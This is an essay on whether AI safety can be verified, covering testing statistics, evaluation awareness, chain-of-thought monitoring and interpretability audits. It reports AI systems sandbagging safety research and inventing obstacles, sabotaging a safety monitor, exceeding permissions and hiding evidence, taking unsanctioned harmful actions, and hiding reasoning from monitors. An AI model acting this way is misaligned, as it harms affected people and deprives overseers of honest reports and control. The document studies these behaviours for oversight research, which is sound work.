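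Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and point out that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the AI system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Their point about other approaches is a fair reply to people who train models on a formal objective. It is less convincing as an argument for proof over testing, because a human tester can recognise a harmful answer when it appears, while a proof needs a definition of harm that covers every possible answer in advance.

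Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. One of Young's results is that the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers can often avoid the hard cases by design, as Omohundro suggests, so the lack of an agreed definition is a more serious obstacle.

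### Networks that people can read

Another option is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed it and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had not been trained on, so they could discard the network and use the program. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is also helped by the fact that everyone agrees what addition is.

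OpenAI researchers tried to make language models readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later part of the model copied the right kind to the end.

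These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a readable equivalent would cost at least $10 billion. Larger sparse models balanced ability and readability better, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also had early results from using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, which could avoid much of the cost. If Cammarata is right that neurons in ordinary networks are mostly readable already, developers have less reason to pay for sparsity.

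The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes formally verified tools written with AI, but its main objection is that people who used them instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete. Tegmark's answer is a law banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. Such a law could remove the competitive disadvantage wherever it applied, but legislators would still have to define the harm that developers must bound.

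## What testing behaviour can establish

People can test a model without understanding the network or having the complete definition of harm that a proof needs. They can run the model on many tasks, count the failures and estimate how often it is likely to fail in future, as a manufacturer would with light bulbs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is

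(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that p is zero, but can rule out values of p that would make such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Under this rule, 3,000 photographs without an error support a claim of less than one error in a thousand. Claiming less than one failure per million tasks requires about 3 million tasks without a failure, and claiming less than one failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one copy running day and night.

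Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than claiming a lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence changes the 3 to 6.9, so the tester needs a little over twice as many trials. Lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many.

Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counted how often five models cheated in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Allowing for chance, its true rate on tasks like these is probably between 11% and 17%. This estimate doesn't require examining the model's internals.

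AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If a checker detects only a share c of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(cn), so a checker that misses half of them doubles the bound.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs for uses such as aircraft control, where the chance of failure in ten hours might have to be one in a billion. Such a program would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

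They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers also could not rely on several separately written programs to catch each other's mistakes. As with Nanda's layered defences, the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that at such low failure rates.

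Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record says about the future. If a system has run for a time T without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

T/(T + t)

A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance that the next year will also be free of failure. Raising that chance to 99.9% would take 999 years without failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

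These results apply when testing is the only evidence. Butler concluded on a NASA web page that developers of life-critical software had no choice but to use formal methods, and some AI researchers turn to proofs for much the same reason. Ashmore (2014) replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli had themselves allowed for an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the same target in about 16 months.

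### Many copies of the same model

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can test as many copies of a model at once as their computers allow. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days. Checking the results could take more effort than producing them. At ten minutes per task, checking 3 million tasks would take a person about 250 years of full-time work, so other AI models would have to do most of it, and they will miss some failures. Even so, a developer with enough computing power could run enough trials to support a claim of less than one failure per million tasks.

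Testing on extra copies of the model helps much less with catastrophes, because the model will also run in many copies once people use it. Suppose it does 100 million tasks a day, or about 36 billion a year. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, showing a 99.9% chance of a year without a catastrophe would take about 36 trillion test tasks without one, so testing alone can't support that claim, however good the tests are.

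For more modest claims, the number of trials matters less than whether the tests resemble real use. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a million copies given the same task provide little more evidence than a few. The rule of three applies only to tasks that come from the same source as the tests. If a share s of real use is of a kind that the tests never include, the most a tester can say is roughly

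failure rate ≤ 3/n + s

If s is 1%, the bound stays near 1% whether the model has passed 3 million tests or 3 billion. Nobody can reliably measure s. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the main weaknesses of testing include a lack of good measures of test coverage and assumptions about future inputs that may not hold.

Retraining a model produces a different system, so the old version's clean record is only indirect evidence about the new one. A developer who releases a model every two months and wants 3 million clean trials of each would need 50,000 a day.

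### Models that recognise tests

A language model can recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Its test results may therefore predict its behaviour in use less reliably than a factory test predicts how long a light bulb will last.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, December 2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

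How much this weakens a clean record depends on what the model does with the suspicion. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it does so in a share a of the runs, only the other runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the bound becomes

3/((1 − a)n)

If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs (a = 96%), only 120,000 of 3 million clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Those runs support a claim of less than one failure in 40,000 tasks, whereas all 3 million would have supported less than one in a million. Even the weaker claim assumes that the runs that raised no suspicion are typical of real use, and they may instead be the dullest tests.

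But a model can consider that it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without acting on it. Anthropic tries to measure when awareness makes a difference. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews test transcripts, and a second model judges whether awareness shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. If 43% is the right value of a, the same 3 million runs would still support a claim of fewer than two failures per million. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

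A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse. In the summer of 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but left it with access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

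Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected it was in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because a model with good intentions and one aiming only to pass the test would both behave well.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. More runs of the same tests wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the results would be the same under either explanation. Changing a model's activations to make it less aware of the test might help, but that is no longer purely behavioural testing.

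The problem seems to be growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing evaluation awareness, and says that outside evaluators detect it mainly by reading models' written reasoning. If models write down less of their reasoning, a fall in stated awareness could mean that they suspect tests less often, or only that they mention their suspicions less often.

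### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can therefore examine the reasoning as well as whether the model passed or failed, and in the Gemini shutdown study it helped to reveal the model's motive. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers from several AI companies and AISI, described written reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety and warned that the opportunity might not last.

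AISI measures how much reasoning models can do unseen by giving them maths problems and not letting them write any working. Until recently, the hardest problems that models could solve this way would take a strong student about 6 minutes. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. These times are estimates, but a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of a student's work unseen can also make fairly complicated decisions that way.

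Models have become better at following instructions about what their written reasoning may contain. In March 2026 they could hardly do this at all, which OpenAI said was encouraging, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports. On a later set of more than 13,000 tasks, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These figures are for fairly short reasoning, and models still struggle to keep such control over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use without being told to.

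Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. Models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their perplexity falls. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss on ordinary text, which developers use most of their computing power trying to reduce. Some architectural changes have the same effect, although The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident they didn't cause the change in Astra. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text that other models produced.

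Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. Their result on reinforcement learning also shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. The March study had found that a common form of this training made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning.

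The loss matters because developers have used written reasoning as evidence. Wang and colleagues say that the ability to monitor models is a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, and that the company has relied partly on written reasoning for it. If there are no false alarms and a bad motive would show in a model's reasoning nine times in ten, innocent-looking reasoning cuts the odds of such a motive to a tenth. If the motive would show only half the time, the odds only halve. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

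### Tests closer to real use

Developers can recover some of this evidence by making tests more like real work. Anthropic builds some of its tests from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "deployment simulation" that uses the company's internal coding traffic to forecast misbehaviour. Across more than 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

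This makes s smaller and gives a model less reason to suspect a test. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 such tasks would probably occur in fewer than one in 18,000. But past traffic consists of requests to earlier models, and people are likely to give a more capable model different work. Anthropic also accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

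Real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. AISI had checked four earlier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases. OpenAI's researchers later noticed during their own work that Astra, when given safety tasks, was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's written reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

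Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could measure it. They gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the work was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. They still don't know why. One of them, Marcus Williams, suggests that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly, which would be less worrying than deliberate sabotage. OpenAI can now use the test to check later models for the same fault, but the test came after Astra had already been doing safety research badly.

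A developer can also release a model in stages. If early users give it 100,000 tasks a day, it will have done 3 million after a month, and because these tasks are real, it is less likely to behave as if it were in a test. But the early users may not be typical, and a failure that needs wider access can't appear yet. The evidence also comes after deployment has begun, so any failures will happen to real people. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the developer should expect about three failures in that month.

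## What examining model internals has found and missed

A model that behaves well only because it detects signs of a test may still differ in its activations from one that always behaves well, so interpretability might provide evidence testing can't. Researchers check whether present tools are good enough by running auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

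### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the way developers train models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. According to the documents, all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 mistaken preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. It also acted on preferences left out of this training, so it seemed to have learned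 to please reward models in general.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all of them found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

Access clearly mattered, but it's unclear how much examining internals contributed to the success, because the training data contained the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same task, agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Anthropic's earlier agents, introduced in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on text that included the invented documents and failed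 when it hadn't. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the data. A developer can search its own models' training data directly, but this won't reveal a flaw that no document describes.

### What an audit of behaviour can catch

An interpretability tool is worth adding to an audit only if it finds something that reading the outputs would miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much reading the outputs misses. It reports a test of a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and describes no tools for examining activations.

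Researchers trained three saboteur models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. These models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when the work was for Anthropic, but mostly behaved normally otherwise. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was working again. The researchers also included two harmless models in the set.

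An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent's reports would have exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The audit was harder than usual because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, but it was easier in other ways because the saboteurs sometimes stated their goal in their written reasoning and nobody had trained them to hide from an audit.

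This is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a current model that openly sabotaged its work. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tried to detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The password let the researchers confirm that the models could do better. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, but the red team could give such models odd habits to confuse the investigators.

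The investigators, or blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
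|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and only weak signs in Oak | Raised suspicions even about Yew, a small standard model with extra layers that do nothing |
| Trying different prompts | Improved Cedar less than some harmless models | Often raised scores, even with prompts unrelated to the task |
| Deception probe | Correctly gave Cedar high scores but did not work on Oak | Gave false alarms, for example when Baobab used double negatives |
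| Training on one correct example | Restored full performance in both, though the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises | Raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points |

A probe is a simple weighted sum of a model's activations. The blue team chose the weights to distinguish activations under instructions to pretend to be honest from those under instructions to pretend to be dishonest. Cedar scored high on many tests, more consistently than any other model. The blue team saw this but didn't trust it, because they couldn't tell whether the probe was detecting deception or something else. Even a correct reading is of little use for verification if nobody has good reason to believe it.

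The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. Features for hedging, refusals and programming errors were more prominent in the sandbagging models than in Llama 3.3, the model they were based on. But Llama's most active feature on the tests was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. An investigator might easily have concluded that Llama was sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues remain divided about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped during the game.

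Training on a single correct example removed sandbagging so well that the researchers recommend it even for models nobody suspects, since it works without anyone having to detect the problem. They warn that models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to fix than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. For open-ended work such as safety research, there may be no correct example to train on.

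### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders give investigators a long list of features to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead. The method uses two altered copies of the model under study.

Suppose the model is partway through a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, in one layer, and scale it to length 1. They then insert this list of numbers into a prompt for one of the copies, the verbalizer, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer produces a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to work out the original list of numbers. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is

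L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

the average squared distance between them. The researchers report it as a score:

score = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In the two-neuron layer for cars, dogs and cats, the activation for a car is (1, 0). If the reconstructor reads "a car" and returns (0.9, 0.3), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.1. If the three animals and vehicles are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) and guessing it gives an error of 1, so the score for this car is 0.9.

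Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never processed an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model might be "thinking about" at various points in a text, and trained the copies on these summaries. This brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer to write descriptions that the reconstructor could turn back into the right activation, while also training the reconstructor. This raised the score to 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions still leave out 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

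The two copies might have developed a private code that people would misread. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions refer to something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The new couplet often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

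### When the descriptions are false

Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right general subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

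All of these checks compare descriptions with a text that anyone can read. Nobody can check a description such as "the model suspects a test" this way, and safety auditors care about claims of that kind. The researchers therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence to confirm them. In one audit, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this explanation.

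The method also takes too much compute to use everywhere. At 500 tokens per description, explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output.

### Natural language autoencoders in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective and asked AI agents to find out why it misbehaved. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents could do this without seeing any training data, using only a natural language autoencoder and conversations with the model. Typically, a successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias.

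The natural language autoencoder was trained only on general text, without the invented Oxford documents, so its result is progress for auditors who don't have the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on similar text didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to choose, but someone looking for an unknown flaw might choose the wrong one. Agents with the tool were better at finding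 the cause, but they did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Researchers can also change activations to see what a model does differently, which they call steering. To reduce evaluation awareness, they record a model's activations on a prompt that describes the situation as a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't. If the average difference between the two is v, they replace each activation h with

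h − αv

while the model works, where α sets the strength. If v represents "this is a test", the model should now treat the situation more like real use.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used this kind of intervention to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour in them had depended on recognising that they were tests. Anthropic still considered it better behaved than earlier models. When Anthropic did the same to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in other recent models.

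Such results could also come from a change in general wariness. The difference between the two prompts may include some wariness, and a less wary model might agree to more harmful requests whether or not it suspects a test. A large enough change to the activations can also damage a model. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic limited the change to a tenth of the size of a typical activation, which generally kept the model coherent. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help rule out damage, but it wouldn't show whether the model was less wary in general or less aware of being tested.

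Natural language autoencoders offer a partial check. Anthropic used steering to suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested in nine tests. Six showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, mentions of testing became rarer as the steering got stronger, both in the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations and in what the model wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote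 test prompts to sound more realistic, awareness stayed the same or fell.

These figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't give the true share of runs in which a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed, because it sampled only a small part of each answer. Testers need the true share to know how much evaluation awareness weakens a clean record, and no tool can yet measure it.

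### What interpretability adds to a release decision

Anthropic now includes interpretability results in its system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The most striking results concern early versions of Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how the model added code to a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make, then removed the evidence and called this tidying up. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and a verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection." The agreement between the two methods makes the innocent explanation much harder to believe.

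But the researchers already had the transcript, and the tools helped them interpret it. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it represented these actions as transgressive. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests rather than a discovery about the model's internals.

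In November, Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability as one of four kinds of evidence Anthropic uses, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much its argument depends on interpretability. One of the argument's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread flaw that nobody knows about. Four considerations support this claim: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment that includes both behavioural tests and interpretability.

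thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic considers this last support weaker for Mythos 5.2, because the model is more capable, but thinks the conclusion had more than enough support anyway. If that is right, the decision to release Mythos 5.2 probably didn't depend on interpretability. I find it hard to say what the tools would have had to find to change it.

Their most concrete contribution to that system card, the 43% figure for evaluation awareness that cheema discusses, gives Anthropic a reason to trust good behaviour in those tests less. This is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

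### Random networks and simple baselines

Some interpretability tools score well even on models that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models and scored about as well on standard quality measures.

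A sparse autoencoder can find readable features even in a network with random weights. The word "car" enters a network as the same list of numbers every time, so random layers will turn it into a fairly consistent pattern. The autoencoder can find that pattern, and someone can correctly label it "car", but the label doesn't show what the model has learned to do with the word. An auditor therefore can't rely on readable features alone, and should at least check that a tool gives worse results on a random network. Tests that change an activation and measure the effect on the model's behaviour are more convincing.

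Simple methods are also hard to beat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Nanda and others trained probes to detect concepts on 113 datasets. They made the task difficult in several ways, such as providing few examples or mislabelling some. Probes that used features from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model to discuss a concept worked better than steering its activations.

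Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem when researchers adapt them to answer questions about activations. A model that needed less compute, trained first to reproduce the text just before an activation, often did about as well. Both kinds of model were unreliable, and rewording a question could change their scores by 10%.

However, a prompt is a fair substitute for steering only if the model responds to it as intended. Telling a model "this is not a test" may make it more likely to treat the situation as a test, so methods that work on activations could still be worth using in an audit even if they do worse than prompting on ordinary benchmarks.

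### Flaws that nobody planted

A safety claim based on an audit needs a detection rate, the share of flawed models that the audit would catch. Treutlein and colleagues caught all three saboteurs, but the detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Catching all 56 would support a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, if the models were independent examples. Supporting a rate of 99.9% would require catching about 3,000 without a miss.

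Producing 3,000 flawed models may be feasible for a large developer, but the calculation also assumes that future flaws resemble the planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and training a behaviour directly may make it unusually easy to detect. In 2024 Anthropic studied a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A simple probe based on "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous separated the two cases almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the probe would work on deception that arose naturally.

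Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team designed Cedar to defeat the investigators, and trained it to underperform without having to reason about it first. In a practice game where the red team made little effort to hide anything, the same investigators caught one of two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless ones. So nobody knows whether results on planted flaws overstate or understate how well investigators would find natural ones. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from their ten models, even for sandbagging.

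Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did explain a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. But they knew to look for a flaw because the model had already answered in Russian. Calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the flaws that never showed up in the model's behaviour, which nobody has.

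## What can be proved about a network that has been trained

A trained network is a fixed formula, so in principle someone could use its weights to deduce even flaws that no audit has found. Several research groups are trying to prove how trained networks behave on every input in some range, including untested ones. Their methods differ mainly in how much they rely on understanding what the network has learned.

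### Bounding every input at once

Many networks replace negative results with zero, a step called ReLU. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove an upper limit on the output. Bound propagation sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so their sum can't exceed 2. This limit is correct but loose, because for any x at least one neuron outputs zero, so f(x) equals the size of x and never exceeds 1. The method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that they share an input.

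Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is positive, f(x) = x, and if x is negative, f(x) = −x, so the maximum is 1 either way. One split is enough here because both neurons switch on or off at zero. In general, each neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion.

The best tools put off splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of each neuron gives

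f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel because the bounds are still written in terms of the input, so the limit is exact without any split. Straight-line bounds become loose again in larger networks, so the tools split on the neurons that matter most and recalculate the bounds for each case.

### What verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of those it settled and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

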